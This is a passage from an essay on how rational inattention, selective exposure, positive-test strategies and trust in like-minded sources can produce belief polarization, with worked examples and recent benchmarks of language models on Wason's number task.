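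But readers who expect to hear from others have less reason to read for themselves. *Rationally Inattentive Echo Chambers* (Hu, Li and Tan, 2021) models this problem. Each person divides a limited amount of attention among two biased sources and the other people. Each source sends conclusive news if its own state of the world is true and otherwise sends nothing. The more attention a person pays, the more likely the news is to reach her, and those who have it can pass it on once. Everyone gives the two states equal odds, but each person has a preferred action and loses less if that action turns out to be the mistake. This is mathematically the same as having different priors. A person who loses 3/7 as much from wrongly taking her preferred action as from wrongly taking the other behaves like A with a prior of 0.7.

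Hu and colleagues find that when these preferences are strong, attention is scarce or the population is large, the only equilibrium is one where people attend only to their like-minded source and to others who share their preference. Most hear nothing and become more confident in their view, while a minority receive conclusive news against it and change their minds. In the example of A and B, the majority learned the truth because those sources were good at finding it.

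As a group grows, each member reads less first-hand and relies more on the others. Eventually even the group's total first-hand reading falls, and every member makes worse decisions. Hu and colleagues apply this to platforms that show users the views of all sides, which they model as a single source that reports news about both states. People still benefit only from news against their preferred action, but they can now pass on both kinds of news, so everyone becomes a useful informant to everyone else. Each person then reads as little first-hand as she would in a like-minded group of twice the size, and makes worse decisions than she did with biased sources.

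The harm comes from people leaving the reading to others, so it does not carry over to common exposure, where everyone has to study the evidence. Hu and colleagues also measure how well people decide, not how far apart their opinions are, so a platform that led its users to worse decisions might still bring their opinions closer together.

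## When the reader also chooses how closely to attend

A and B chose among ready-made sources, each with a fixed chance of exposing an error. But a person also decides how closely to attend to a source. She can skim a report, check one table or spend a week on the data. In rational inattention models, a person chooses what to notice and how precisely, and absorbing more information takes more effort.

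The economist Christopher Sims introduced the approach in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), which assumed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a communication channel of limited capacity, like a telegraph line. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) adapted the idea to a choice among a few actions and replaced the fixed limit with a penalty for each unit of information. The person in this model designs her own signal. She can ask any question, as precisely or as vaguely as she likes, but each unit of information in the answers lowers her payoff by *k*.

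In the model, information is a fall in uncertainty, measured by entropy. For a claim with probability *p*, entropy is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). With natural logarithms, it is 0.693 at 50%, 0.611 at 70%, 0.199 at 95% and zero at certainty. Mutual information is the expected fall in a person's entropy from a signal, and her cost is *k* times that amount.

Matějka and McKay show that a person who does this as well as possible will choose act *i* with probability

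*w*ᵢ e^(*v*ᵢ/*k*) / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ e^(*v*ⱼ/*k*)

Here *v*ᵢ is the act's actual payoff in the case at hand, and *w*ᵢ is how often she chooses it on average across all the cases she thinks possible. The payoffs make her more likely to choose the act that is in fact best, while the weights favor the act that looked best beforehand. As *k* rises, her choice depends more on the weights and less on the facts.

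### The example with a price on attention

Suppose that A still gives H a probability of 0.7, that the payoffs are still 1 and −1, and that *k* is 2.

1. She needs only two possible signals, one that makes her act on H and one that makes her act against it. Two different signals leading to the same act would waste attention.
2. By Bayes' rule and the choice formula, H is e^(2/*k*) times as probable after the first signal as after the second. The 2 is the difference between being right and being wrong. By the same argument, "not H" is e^(2/*k*) times as probable after the second signal as after the first.
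3. Only one pair of beliefs satisfies both conditions. The higher one is e^(2/*k*)/(1 + e^(2/*k*)), which for *k* = 2 is 0.731, and the lower one is 0.269.
4. Her two possible posteriors must average out to her prior. She therefore ends at 0.731 with probability 0.93 and at 0.269 with probability 0.07.

Step 3 no longer depends on her prior. When attention takes this much effort, anyone who attends ends with a belief of 0.731 or 0.269, and her prior affects only how likely each is. No weighted average of these two numbers can equal a prior above 0.731, so someone who starts there does not look.

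A herself pays little attention. Attending raises her expected payoff from 0.400 to 0.462, but the effort takes away 0.057, leaving a gain of about 0.005. Her signal points to H in 97% of the cases where H is true, and points against it in only 16% of the cases where H is false. She has chosen a rather poor like-minded source because a better one would take too much effort.

B, who starts at 0.3, does the same in the other direction. If H is true, he still ends at 0.269 about 84% of the time. This figure depends heavily on the price, as the table shows.

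| Price *k* | Beliefs after attending | A's signal is right if H is true | A's signal is right if H is false | If H is true, share of B's camp that ends below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 or 0.02 | 99% | 96% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.88 or 0.12 | 96% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.73 or 0.27 | 97% | 16% | 84% |
| above 2.36 | neither attends | – | – | none (all stay at 0.3) |

When attending closely takes little effort, A's signal barely leans, because she can detect whichever case is true. It leans when close attention takes more effort, because she then tries less hard to detect the case she thinks less likely.

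At *k* = 2, most pairs like A and B start 0.40 apart and end 0.46 apart. Exchanging what they learned would again return them to 0.7 and 0.3, so their inattention added only 0.06 to the gap. The two camps' averages move slightly closer, from 0.40 to 0.37 apart, because a few members of B's camp discover that H is true. Large gaps can persist at this value of *k*, but only between people who began far apart. Readers who start at 0.95 and 0.05, for example, look at nothing and stay where they are.

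Matějka and McKay point out that multiplying all the payoffs by some number has the same effect on behavior as dividing *k* by it, so if A's stakes doubled she would attend more closely and end at 0.88 or 0.12. In Sims's version her capacity is fixed, so she could not attend more closely when more was at stake. Someone who always takes a safe act, and so never investigates, may also start to investigate when a third act becomes available whose payoff depends heavily on the facts. Once informed, she may choose a risky act that she had previously ignored.

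### Confirmation, complacency and clusters

Nimark and Sundaresan (2019), in *Inattention and belief polarization*, name two effects that also appear in this example. The confirmation effect is that people choose signals that are more likely to reinforce what they already believe. The complacency effect is that people with more precise beliefs choose less informative signals, and if their beliefs are precise enough, they choose signals with no information at all. In the example, a reader at 50% absorbs 0.111 units of information and expects her signal to point either way equally often. At 70% she absorbs 0.029 units and expects it to confirm her view 93% of the time. Above 73% she absorbs nothing.

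Together the two effects can split a population of identical people. Suppose everyone starts by giving H a probability of 0.5, H is true, *k* is 2 and each person attends separately. About 73% of them end up giving H a probability of 0.731, and the other 27% end up at 0.269. None of them then finds it worthwhile to look again, so the two clusters are permanent. They all had the same prior, spent the same effort and designed the same signal, so only chance separated them. In Nimark and Sundaresan's model, the clusters form over time at opposite ends of the range of belief.

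Seeing the same evidence should shrink a split of this kind. If two people from opposite clusters share what they learned, they both return to 50%, whereas A and B would still be 40 points apart. Pooling a hundred independent signals would leave everyone almost certain of the truth. So a gap that remains after a full exchange of evidence cannot come from luck among people who started out alike and read the evidence the same way.

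Nimark and Sundaresan's main cost function makes cost proportional to the signal's channel capacity, rather than to the fall in entropy as in the example. Channel capacity is the most information the signal could carry to any reader, whatever their prior, so a given signal costs everyone the same. The fall in entropy also depends on the reader, and it is small for a reader who is already nearly certain. Nimark and Sundaresan find that the complacency effect holds uniformly when cost is proportional to capacity, but not when it is proportional to the fall in entropy. This is probably because the entropy-based cost is lower for confident readers, which partly offsets their weaker interest in looking.

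### When a person's current position decides what she learns

In all these examples, some members of a camp drift away from the truth, but the camp's average does not. *The Status Quo and Belief Polarization of Inattentive Agents* (Novák, Matveenko and Ravaioli, 2024) shows that the average can drift too when there are more than two possibilities. In its theory, a person's status quo, what she gets if she changes nothing, determines which possibilities she bothers to tell apart.

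In their introductory example, Alice and Bob must each decide whether to give up what they have for something new. They could be two researchers considering the same new method. The new option may be bad, medium or good, with payoffs of 0, 0.6 and 1. Both think the three equally likely, so they both expect a payoff of 0.53. Alice's current position is worth 0.45 to her, and Bob's is worth 0.7 to him. Each can ask questions of the form "Is it bad?", at a small cost per question.

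Alice would switch if the new option were medium or good, so she asks only whether it is bad. Bob would switch only if it were good, so he asks only whether it is good. A second question would not change either decision.

| True payoff of the new option | What Alice then expects | What Bob then expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (bad) | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 (medium) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 (good) | 0.8 | 1 |

If the new option is medium, Alice learns that it is not bad and Bob learns that it is not good. She now expects 0.8 and he expects 0.3, although they started with the same belief and neither received a misleading answer. The true value is 0.6, and Bob has moved in the wrong direction. Everyone in his position would ask the same question and get the same answer, so his error is not due to bad luck. Novák and colleagues point out that this distinguishes their theory from Nimark and Sundaresan's, in which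 people with the same prior always choose the same kind of signal and diverge only if their signals turn out differently.

The result also holds when people aren't limited to yes-or-no questions. Novák and colleagues go on to let people design any signal, with a penalty proportional to the fall in entropy, as Matějka and McKay do. Each person still learns mainly whether the new option is better or worse than what she has. On average over the signals she might receive, her expectation rises if the true payoff is above her status quo and falls if it is below. It therefore moves away from the truth exactly when the true payoff lies between her status quo and her prior expectation. This happens to Bob when the new option is medium, because its payoff of 0.6 lies between his prior expectation of 0.53 and his status quo of 0.7. With a penalty of 0.2 per unit of information, the average expectation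 in a large group of people like Alice would then rise from 0.53 to about 0.62, while in a large group like Bob it would fall to about 0.49. The split is smaller than with yes-or-no questions because, at this penalty, people choose signals that are sometimes wrong.

This cannot happen with only two possibilities, because the true payoff is then either the lowest or the highest possible and can't lie between the status quo and the prior expectation. For a yes-or-no claim H, there is also a direct proof that covers every kind of signal. Let *p* be a person's prior on H and *q* the posterior that a signal leaves her with. When H is true, a signal that leads to *q* is *q*/*p* times as likely as she expected. Her average posterior when H is true is therefore the average of *q*² over all signals, divided by *p*. Since *q* averages to *p* over all signals, the average of *q*² is at least *p*², so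 her average posterior when H is true is at least *p*.

This guarantee covers all the cases in which a claim is true, taken together, but need not hold in each one. For example, "the new option is not good" is a yes-or-no claim that is true in two cases, bad and medium. Alice's probability for it rises from 2/3 to 1 in the bad case but falls to 1/2 in the medium one. Many disputed claims combine several possibilities like this, so a whole camp can move away from the truth about them even if all its members reason perfectly.

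Alice and Bob have also both made the right decision. She gains by switching to an option worth 0.6, and he does better to stay at 0.7. Neither has any reason to investigate further, and Bob would not learn from the outcome that he underrates the new option. But their beliefs may cause harm later if they use them for something else. Novák and colleagues give the example of two people with phones worth 0.4 and 0.6 who consider a new model that could be worth 0, 0.5 or 1. It is actually worth 0.5, but the owner of the worse phone comes to expect 0.75 and the other 0.25. Then a second new phone appears. Both know it could be worth 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and it is actually worth 0.7. The owner of the better phone buys it. The other buys the first model, because she expects it to be worth 0.75, which is more than the second could be worth, and so she gets the worse of the two new phones. Similarly,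 a researcher may ask only whether a problem is serious enough to make her change projects, and later publish an estimate of how serious it is based on the same beliefs.

If Alice and Bob compare notes, the gap closes completely, because "not bad" and "not good" together mean "medium". It would not close if they exchanged only their decisions, which are also consistent with an option worth 0.5 or 0.65. (Novák and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory as well, and people's beliefs split as predicted, but by less.)

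### Paying to study evidence, and paying to change one's mind

Two people given the same evidence may not absorb the same amount of it. Vaccari (2024) builds a model around this in *Belief patterns with information processing*. Everyone receives the same report, which has two parts. Superficial reading reveals only the first part, which is right 60% of the time. Close reading also reveals the second, which is right 80% of the time. Readers get a payoff of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 if they read closely.

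Suppose two readers start at 0.7 and 0.3, and the first part of the report supports the claim while the second contradicts it. After skimming, the first reader is at 0.78 and the second at 0.39. Studying the second part would be worth only about 0.02 to the first reader, because she is already nearly as likely to be right as the second part is, so she stops. It would be worth 0.19 to the second reader, so he studies it and falls to 0.14. The gap between them has grown from 0.40 to 0.64, and they have moved in opposite directions after receiving the same report. If the first reader had also studied the second part, she would have fallen to 0.47 and the gap would have shrunk to 0.33.

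In Vaccari's example, readers check unwelcome evidence carefully instead of avoiding it, and accept welcome evidence after a quick look. Psychologists have often observed this behavior, and here it is the best use of the readers' effort. The two parts of the report conflict 44% of the time, which widens the gap between the two readers to 0.64. In the other 56% of cases, the gap shrinks to 0.06. On average, the report still brings the readers closer together, to about 0.31 apart.

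Organizers of common exposure therefore have to make sure that everyone studies all the material. If they just send both sides the same documents, each side may study only the parts that trouble it.

In *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, Hyland and Albarracin (2025) model a person for whom changing a belief itself takes effort. She weighs that effort against how useful the new belief would be to her. They measure the effort by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the effort counts exactly as much as fitting the evidence, and nothing else matters to her, she updates by Bayes' rule. If it counts twice as much, she takes the square root of every likelihood ratio. The farmer's positive test, with its ratio of 4, would then count as a ratio of 2 and take her from 30% to 46%, instead of the 63% that Bayes'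 rule gives.

Such reluctance slows people down, but it does not by itself split them, because both sides still move in the direction of the evidence. A split requires something that favors one direction over the other, and Hyland and Albarracin think that social rewards often do this. A politician who changes her mind, for example, may lose her party's trust. They cite studies in which American partisans expected their own side to react much worse to dissent than it actually did. Their simulations reproduce confirmation bias and polarization only qualitatively, and they don't estimate how strong these effects are in real people. Their model also lets beliefs depend on more than the evidence, so such a split would not be rational selective exposure in the sense used for A and B. Exchanging evidence should do little to close the split, because a lack of evidence didn't cause it.

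### Is entropy the right price?

The entropy cost depends on how much uncertainty a person loses, not on how much work they do, which gives odd results when people use ready-made sources. If a neutral source is right 80% of the time and *k* is 2, the cost of absorbing its report is 0.385 for a person at 50%, 0.078 for a person at 95%, and 0.016 for a person at 99%. But if the source is an article that takes an hour to read, it takes all three of them an hour.

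In a choice between two acts, this discount makes no difference for the neutral source, which is worth nothing to anyone more than 80% sure. But it matters for A's like-minded source, which is worth 0.012 to a reader who is 99% sure of H. At *k* = 0.3, the entropy cost of reading it is 0.009, so she reads it. If the cost depends instead on the source's capacity, it is 0.085, so she does not. A model with entropy costs may therefore overstate how willing very confident people are to check their views, and so understate how long extreme opinions last. The result that everyone who attends ends with a belief of 0.731 or 0.269 also depends on the entropy cost. If the cost were the same for everyone, final beliefs would vary with the prior.

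Matějka and McKay acknowledge that their results depend crucially on the cost function, and they defend it for a person who asks her own questions. The entropy cost is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she expects to need. Suppose she wants to check ten independent claims. If each has a probability of 50%, she needs ten questions. If each has a probability of 99%, she can start by asking whether all ten are true, and about 90% of the time the answer is yes and she is finished, so her confidence saves her work. This defense is good for someone who can question an expert or search a database, but it is weak for someone reading an article, and people choosing between like-minded and opposing sources are usually choosing between articles.

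*Rational Inattention* (2025) offers another justification for measuring information with entropy. If a person reports a probability and is scored by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what turned out to be true, a signal raises her expected score by exactly its mutual information with the truth. This is a good reason to use entropy to measure how much a forecaster has learned, but it does not show that her effort rises in proportion to what she learns.

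Matějka and McKay's formula depends on using entropy to measure information costs. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same approach can produce a much wider class of choice patterns with other information costs. *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs* (Hébert and Woodford, 2020) and *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) propose costs that can depend on how similar two possibilities are. With entropy, similarity doesn't matter, so telling medium from good has the same information cost as telling bad from good. In Alice and Bob's example, medium is closer to good than to bad. If similar possibilities are harder to tell apart, Bob's question therefore has a higher information cost than Alice's, and the sizes of their errors would change.

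The preference for like-minded information appears in models with entropy costs, but also in those with a fixed cost per reading or capacity costs, and in the model of Hu and colleagues, so it does not depend on entropy. How far apart people end up, and at what point confident people stop looking for information, depend much more on the cost a model assumes.

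## When researchers test their own hypotheses where they expect them to hold

Researchers choose which tests to run as well as which reports to read. Someone with a hypothesis usually tests it on cases where they expect the effect to occur, which psychologists call a positive test. Two groups that do this with different hypotheses will collect different data, much as readers who choose different sources see different evidence. Many psychologists have treated the habit as an error, mainly because of an experiment that Peter Wason reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960).

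### Wason's number rule

Wason gave 29 psychology students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that these followed a simple rule. They tried to discover the rule by writing down more sets of three numbers, giving a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fit. He told them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order."

Six students announced the right rule on their first try, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one announced nothing. Nearly all the wrong rules were too narrow, such as "increasing by two." One student tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5, was told each time that the numbers fit the rule, and announced that the rule was to add two. More tests like these would never have revealed her mistake, because every set that increases by two is also in increasing order.

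The six students whose first answer was right had tried eight sets each on average, while those whose first answer was wrong had tried fewer than four. The ratio of sets that contradicted a student's stated reasons to sets that fitted them averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the others. Wason interpreted the results following the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. He concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem doesn't look scientific.

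Wason considered whether the students expected only one right answer, as in school puzzles about number series. But that explanation is a poor fit for the nine who announced at least one more wrong rule after learning that their first was wrong. Farris and Revlin (1989), in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, object that there are several ways to evaluate a hypothesis critically and that Wason concentrated on one.

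### The test most likely to refute

Klayman and Ha (1987) make a more damaging correction in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They point out that "seeking disconfirmation" can mean either testing cases where the hypothesis says the effect should be absent, which is a negative test, or testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. Wason designed his task so that these are the same cases, but in other settings they often differ.

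Suppose that 10 of the 100 wells in a district are contaminated, and a hydrologist hypothesizes that they are the 10 nearest a factory. In fact, only 5 of those 10 are contaminated, and the other 5 contaminated wells are elsewhere. If she tests one of the 10 wells nearest the factory, there is a 50% chance that she will find it clean, which would refute her hypothesis. If she tests one of the other 90, there is only a 5.6% chance that she will find it contaminated, which would also refute it. Testing three different wells near the factory would refute her hypothesis 92% of the time, compared with 16% for three wells elsewhere.

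Now suppose that 60 wells are contaminated, including all 10 near the factory. She is still wrong, because she thinks the other 90 are clean. Testing a well near the factory (a positive test) can never show this, so it is as useless to her as an adviser who tells everybody to drill. Testing one of the other wells (a negative test) would show it in 50 cases out of 90, or 55.6%.

If her hypothesis had been too broad, for example that all 30 wells in the valley were contaminated when only the 10 near the factory were, only positive tests could have refuted it, by finding a clean well among the 30. Negative tests can reveal only cases that a hypothesis wrongly leaves out.

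She can't know in advance which kind of mistake she has made, but Klayman and Ha show that she can still make a reasonable guess. If her hypothesis covers about as many cases as the truth does, and both cover a share *t* of all cases, then

chance that a positive test refutes = chance that a negative test refutes × (1 − *t*)/*t*

In the first example *t* is 10%, so the factor is 9. For a condition that affects 1% of people, it is 99. The factor falls below 1 only when the effect occurs in more than half of all cases. Klayman and Ha argue that most real hypotheses concern effects that occur in a minority of cases, citing examples such as schizophrenia, which affects less than 1% of people. They also argue that people rarely have much confidence in a hypothesis they think is far too broad or too narrow.

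The formula assumes that the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the true rule. Only about a sixth of three-number sequences are increasing, so Wason's rule also described a minority. Positive tests failed because the hypothesis "increasing by two" is much narrower than the rule, and every sequence that fits the hypothesis also fits the rule.

Real tests also sometimes give wrong results, so one failure doesn't prove a hypothesis false. If the laboratory misreports 5% of wells and only 10 are contaminated, a positive test is 10 times as likely to fail if the hydrologist is wrong in the way described as if she is right, while a negative test is only twice as likely to fail. Klayman and Ha advise choosing the test whose chance of failing is furthest above the rate at which even the best possible hypothesis would fail.

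They also describe a variation on Wason's task that greatly improved success. In 1980 Tweney and colleagues labeled increasing sets "DAX" and all others "MED," instead of telling people whether a set fitted the rule. People ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they now had two hypotheses, one about each label, and ran positive tests of both.

### Information gain and rare events

Later accounts judged a test by how much one could expect to learn from it, rather than by its chance of refuting the hypothesis. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, applied this idea to another of Wason's puzzles. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 2 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on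 the other" is true. Only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule, so the logical choice is A and 7. About 4% of people choose these two, while 46% choose A and 2, and 33% choose A alone.

Oaksford and Chater assume that people are deciding whether the rule holds or letters and numbers are unrelated. A card's expected information gain is how much turning it is expected to reduce entropy, the measure of uncertainty used in models of rational inattention. The table gives this gain in bits, starting from even odds between the two possibilities. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The higher the number, the more useful it is to turn the card.

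| Card | Vowels and even numbers both rare (10%) | Both common (50%) | Ordinary letters and digits (19% vowels, 50% even) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| K | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both features are rare, the ranking matches what people choose. If the rule holds, about 53% of cards with an even number have a vowel on the back, compared with 10% if letters and numbers are unrelated, so turning the 2 is informative. Turning the 7 is less informative because it usually reveals a consonant whether or not the rule holds. Oaksford and Chater's everyday example is the claim that eating tripe makes people sick. If few people eat tripe and few are sick, it makes more sense to ask sick people what they ate than to ask healthy people.

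The result depends on this rarity assumption, which is false for ordinary letters and digits, since half of all digits are even. Oaksford and Chater answer that properties involved in causal relations are usually rare, and that people bring this expectation to the puzzle. If so, choosing the 2 is a good habit applied where it doesn't help. Klayman and Ha had reached a similar conclusion without measuring information. They regard positive testing as a useful default that is inappropriate for this task.

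Evans and Over argued that the account was wrong about how people ought to choose and could not fit some of the experimental data. Laming argued that its psychological assumptions could not be justified and that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. Oaksford and Chater replied in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996) that an equivalent measure meets Evans and Over's first objection, and that a modified model fits the disputed data.

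The original measure, the fall in entropy, can miss a change in belief. If evidence moves someone from 25% to 75% confidence in a hypothesis, her entropy is unchanged, but the Kullback-Leibler divergence between her new and old beliefs is above zero. Averaged over all possible results, though, the two measures are equal, so they rank the cards the same way.

### Why a good question starts from one's own hypothesis

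The aim of Wason's number task is to find the true rule among many, and testing one's current guess is only a means to that end. *Hypothesis Generation, Sparse Categories, and the Positive Test Strategy* (Navarro and Perfors, 2011) treats the task as a version of twenty questions, where the best question splits the remaining possibilities in half.

A learner who could hold every plausible rule in mind would look for a question whose answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no," and would have no reason to favor positive tests. But people can think of only a few rules at a time. Navarro and Perfors assume that the plausible rules are sparse, meaning that on average each covers less than half of all instances. Most instances then fit only a few of the rules, so the likely answer is "no," which eliminates little. Choosing an instance that fits the rule one has in mind makes "yes" more likely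 and brings the chances closer to even.

The advantage of positive tests shrinks as the number of remaining possible rules grows. If there are 10, each covering a random 10% of instances, and the learner has one of them in mind, a positive test gives her 0.66 bits of information on average and a negative test 0.35. If there are 100, the figures are 0.49 and 0.46, so it hardly matters which she runs.

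Navarro and Perfors also offer a reason why rules should be sparse. People like categories whose members resemble each other more than they resemble things outside the category. The members of a small group, such as "mother, father, daughter, son," can be unusually alike, while the similarity within a large group tends toward the average. When Navarro and Perfors scored all 32,768 possible groups of 15 kinship terms, the highest-scoring ones were small.

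Navarro and Perfors acknowledge that their calculation simplifies by treating the rules as unrelated. Wason's rules were closely related. Any set that fits "consecutive even numbers" also fits "increasing by two," and any set that fits "increasing by two" also fits "increasing," so a long run of "yes" answers to sets like 8 10 12 can't distinguish between them. Navarro and Perfors conclude that positive testing is the best strategy available to a learner with limited memory, though it sometimes fails. They also expect its advantage to shrink as alternatives are eliminated, and cite an experiment in which people did better by starting with confirmatory tests and then switching to disconfirmatory ones.

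### Two groups, each testing its own hypothesis

Suppose a second team of hydrologists thinks the contaminated wells are the 10 nearest an old landfill. If only 10 wells in the district are contaminated, 5 near each site, positive testing will soon correct both teams. Each team has only an 8% chance of finding no clean well in its first three tests.

But suppose 60 wells are contaminated, including all 20 near the two sites. Each team gives its own hypothesis a probability of 0.60, the other team's 0.20, and the wider contamination 0.20. Each then tests its own wells and finds them all contaminated.

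| Probability | Before testing | After testing its own wells | After sharing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory team: only the factory wells are contaminated | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Landfill team: only the factory wells are contaminated | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Each team: 60 wells are contaminated | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 |

After one test, the gap between the teams over the factory hypothesis grows from 40 points to 75, and further tests near the same site will not change it. When the teams share their data, they agree completely, because each team's successes refute the other's hypothesis. Readers A and B, by contrast, returned to their different priors when they compared notes. If the hydrologists exchanged only their conclusions, each team would hear a claim that its own data had already ruled out.

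The factory team knows it has a 25% chance of being wrong, and a test at one of the other 90 wells could show that it is. It may still have good reason not to run one. If its job is only to decide whether to close the factory wells, the result can't change its decision. Klayman and Ha make a similar point about an employer who may worry more about hiring an incompetent applicant than about rejecting a good one, and so should check the people she expects to be competent. If the team has to map the contamination, the test is worth running unless it is expensive. And if the team never thought of wider contamination, one test would make it certain of its hypothesis, and it would see no reason to look elsewhere.

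Researchers who disagree about AI could end up in the same position. One group might claim that a safety method fails when someone is trying to break it, and test it against attackers. Another might claim that the method works in ordinary use, and test it there. Both claims could be true and pass every test. Any remaining disagreement would either concern cases neither group had tested or come from each group assuming that its own results held everywhere. Sharing data would correct that assumption, but the untested cases would need new experiments.

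### Scientists and language models

The sources here offer little evidence of how much positive testing hinders working scientists. Navarro and Perfors list scientific research among the settings where people favor positive tests, citing Mahoney and de Monbruen's 1977 study of problem-solving bias and Dunbar's 1993 study of concept discovery, but they give no figures. Wason's students worked alone, in sessions of about 45 minutes at most. A scientist has rivals whose positive tests of other hypotheses can serve as negative tests of hers, as they did for the two teams.

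In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models and settings on a version of Wason's task with many different hidden rules and up to 45 turns. Without special instructions, success rates ranged from 6% to 73%. Models that ran more tests contradicting their current guess generally succeeded more often.

Two prompts adapted from research on people, one of them the DAX and MED version, raised average success from 42% to 56% among the six models that reason at length before answering. Among the five that answer directly, the DAX and MED prompt lowered average success from 19% to 13%, while the other raised it to 25%. Success can also improve without more negative testing. When Jhaveri and colleagues switched on extended reasoning in one model, Qwen3-32B, its success rose from 33% to 41%, although it ran far fewer tests that contradicted its guess.

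*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses categories instead of numbers, partly because the original puzzle was probably in the models' training data. A model might be given three vertebrates, for example, when the hidden rule is "animals." Across twelve models, those that ran a larger share of positive tests found the rule less often (a rank correlation of −0.78). The best, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of games, and 27% of its tests were positive. For the models without extended reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests were positive, and none of these models found the rule in more than 41% of games.

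Bertolazzi and colleagues call the share of positive tests "confirmation bias," but they chose the starting examples so that a model's first guess would usually be too narrow. Positive tests cannot refute a guess that is too narrow, so their benchmark favors negative tests by design. Jhaveri and colleagues likewise note that their hidden rules are generally broad. Neither result shows that a model would do better with negative tests on a problem like the 10 contaminated wells, where negative tests would take far longer to reveal the mistake.

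## Choosing whom to listen to when reliability is uncertain

Readers A and B knew how often their sources were right, but people seldom know this about the colleagues, experts and newspapers they rely on, so they have to estimate it. While the answer to a question is still unknown, a listener can check a source's claims about it only against what she already thinks. She will therefore tend to trust sources that agree with her, and this can be sound reasoning.

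### Judging a source by whether it agrees

Suppose Clara thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, and a colleague tells her whether he believes it. He is either a good source, who is always right, or an ordinary one, who is right 70% of the time. She thinks the two are equally likely.

1. A good source would call the claim true with probability 0.80, because that is the probability she gives to its being true.
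2. An ordinary source would call it true with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.
3. If her colleague calls it true, the chance that he is good rises from 0.50 to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.62), or 0.56.
4. If he calls it false, the chance falls to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.38), or 0.34.

Clara is reasoning correctly. She thinks the claim is probably true, so she should expect a good source to agree with her more often than an ordinary one does. On average, she expects her trust in him to stay the same. She expects him to agree 71% of the time, which would put her trust at 0.56, and to disagree 29% of the time, which would put it at 0.34, and the weighted average is 0.50. If she had thought the claim 50% likely, she would have learned nothing about him from his answer.

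She also learns about the claim. She expects him to be right 85% of the time overall, so his agreement would raise her probability that the claim is true from 0.80 to 0.96, and his disagreement would lower it to 0.41.

David gives the same claim a probability of 0.2 and hears the same colleague call it true. He rises to 0.59 and Clara to 0.96, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.60 to 0.37. But they now disagree about how reliable the colleague is. Suppose the colleague goes on to call other, unrelated claims true, with Clara starting at 0.8 and David at 0.2 each time.

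| What the colleague has done | Clara's probability that he is good | David's probability that he is good |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sided with Clara once | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Sided with Clara five times | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| Sided with Clara ten times | 0.93 | 0.002 |

After five claims, the colleague says a sixth is true. Clara and David had no view on it, so both started at 0.5. Clara goes to 0.93 and David to 0.71. They heard the same report, but they are now 22 points apart because they disagreed about the other five claims.

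If they can choose whom to consult next, Clara will go back to this colleague and David will look for someone else. So they will choose like-minded sources even if they want to publish accurate probabilities, not just choose between two actions. Newspapers whose readers judge them this way have a reason to agree with their readers. The preference for like-minded sources is weaker when a source shows evidence that listeners can check for themselves.

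If Clara's opinions are as good as she thinks, she will eventually trust the right sources. A good source will agree with her on 80% of claims and an ordinary one on 62%, so over enough claims she can tell them apart. Horner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, study a judge who hears an expert and a quack. They find that judges with more precise information of their own are more likely to identify the expert, and conclude that hearing competing sources of uncertain reliability may widen the gap between well-informed and badly informed audiences.

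### Overrating one's own judgment

Suppose Clara still gives her opinions a probability of 0.8, but only 60% of them are true. A source who is always right will then agree with her on about 18 claims out of 30. She would expect a good source to agree on 24, so after 30 claims she gives him only a 4% chance of being good. She will be almost certain that a source who shares all her opinions, mistakes included, is good.

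Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) base a model on this kind of error in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*. People in the model learn about a series of unrelated questions, such as whether masks work or how much fraud there was in an election. They judge each source by comparing its reports with their own reasoning, which they believe is unbiased but which leans slightly toward the position their political side favors.

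A small lean toward one's own side can greatly affect whom a person trusts if her own reasoning is not very accurate. In the model, a source's accuracy is the correlation between its reports and the truth. A person can't observe that directly, so she estimates it by dividing the correlation between the reports and her own reasoning by the accuracy of her reasoning. Suppose her reasoning has a correlation of 0.1 with the truth and 0.05 with her side's position, which is itself unrelated to the truth. She would then estimate the accuracy of a source that only repeats her side's position as 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, when it is actually 0.

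- A neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 has a correlation of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 with her reasoning. She divides by 0.1 and correctly estimates its accuracy at 0.6.
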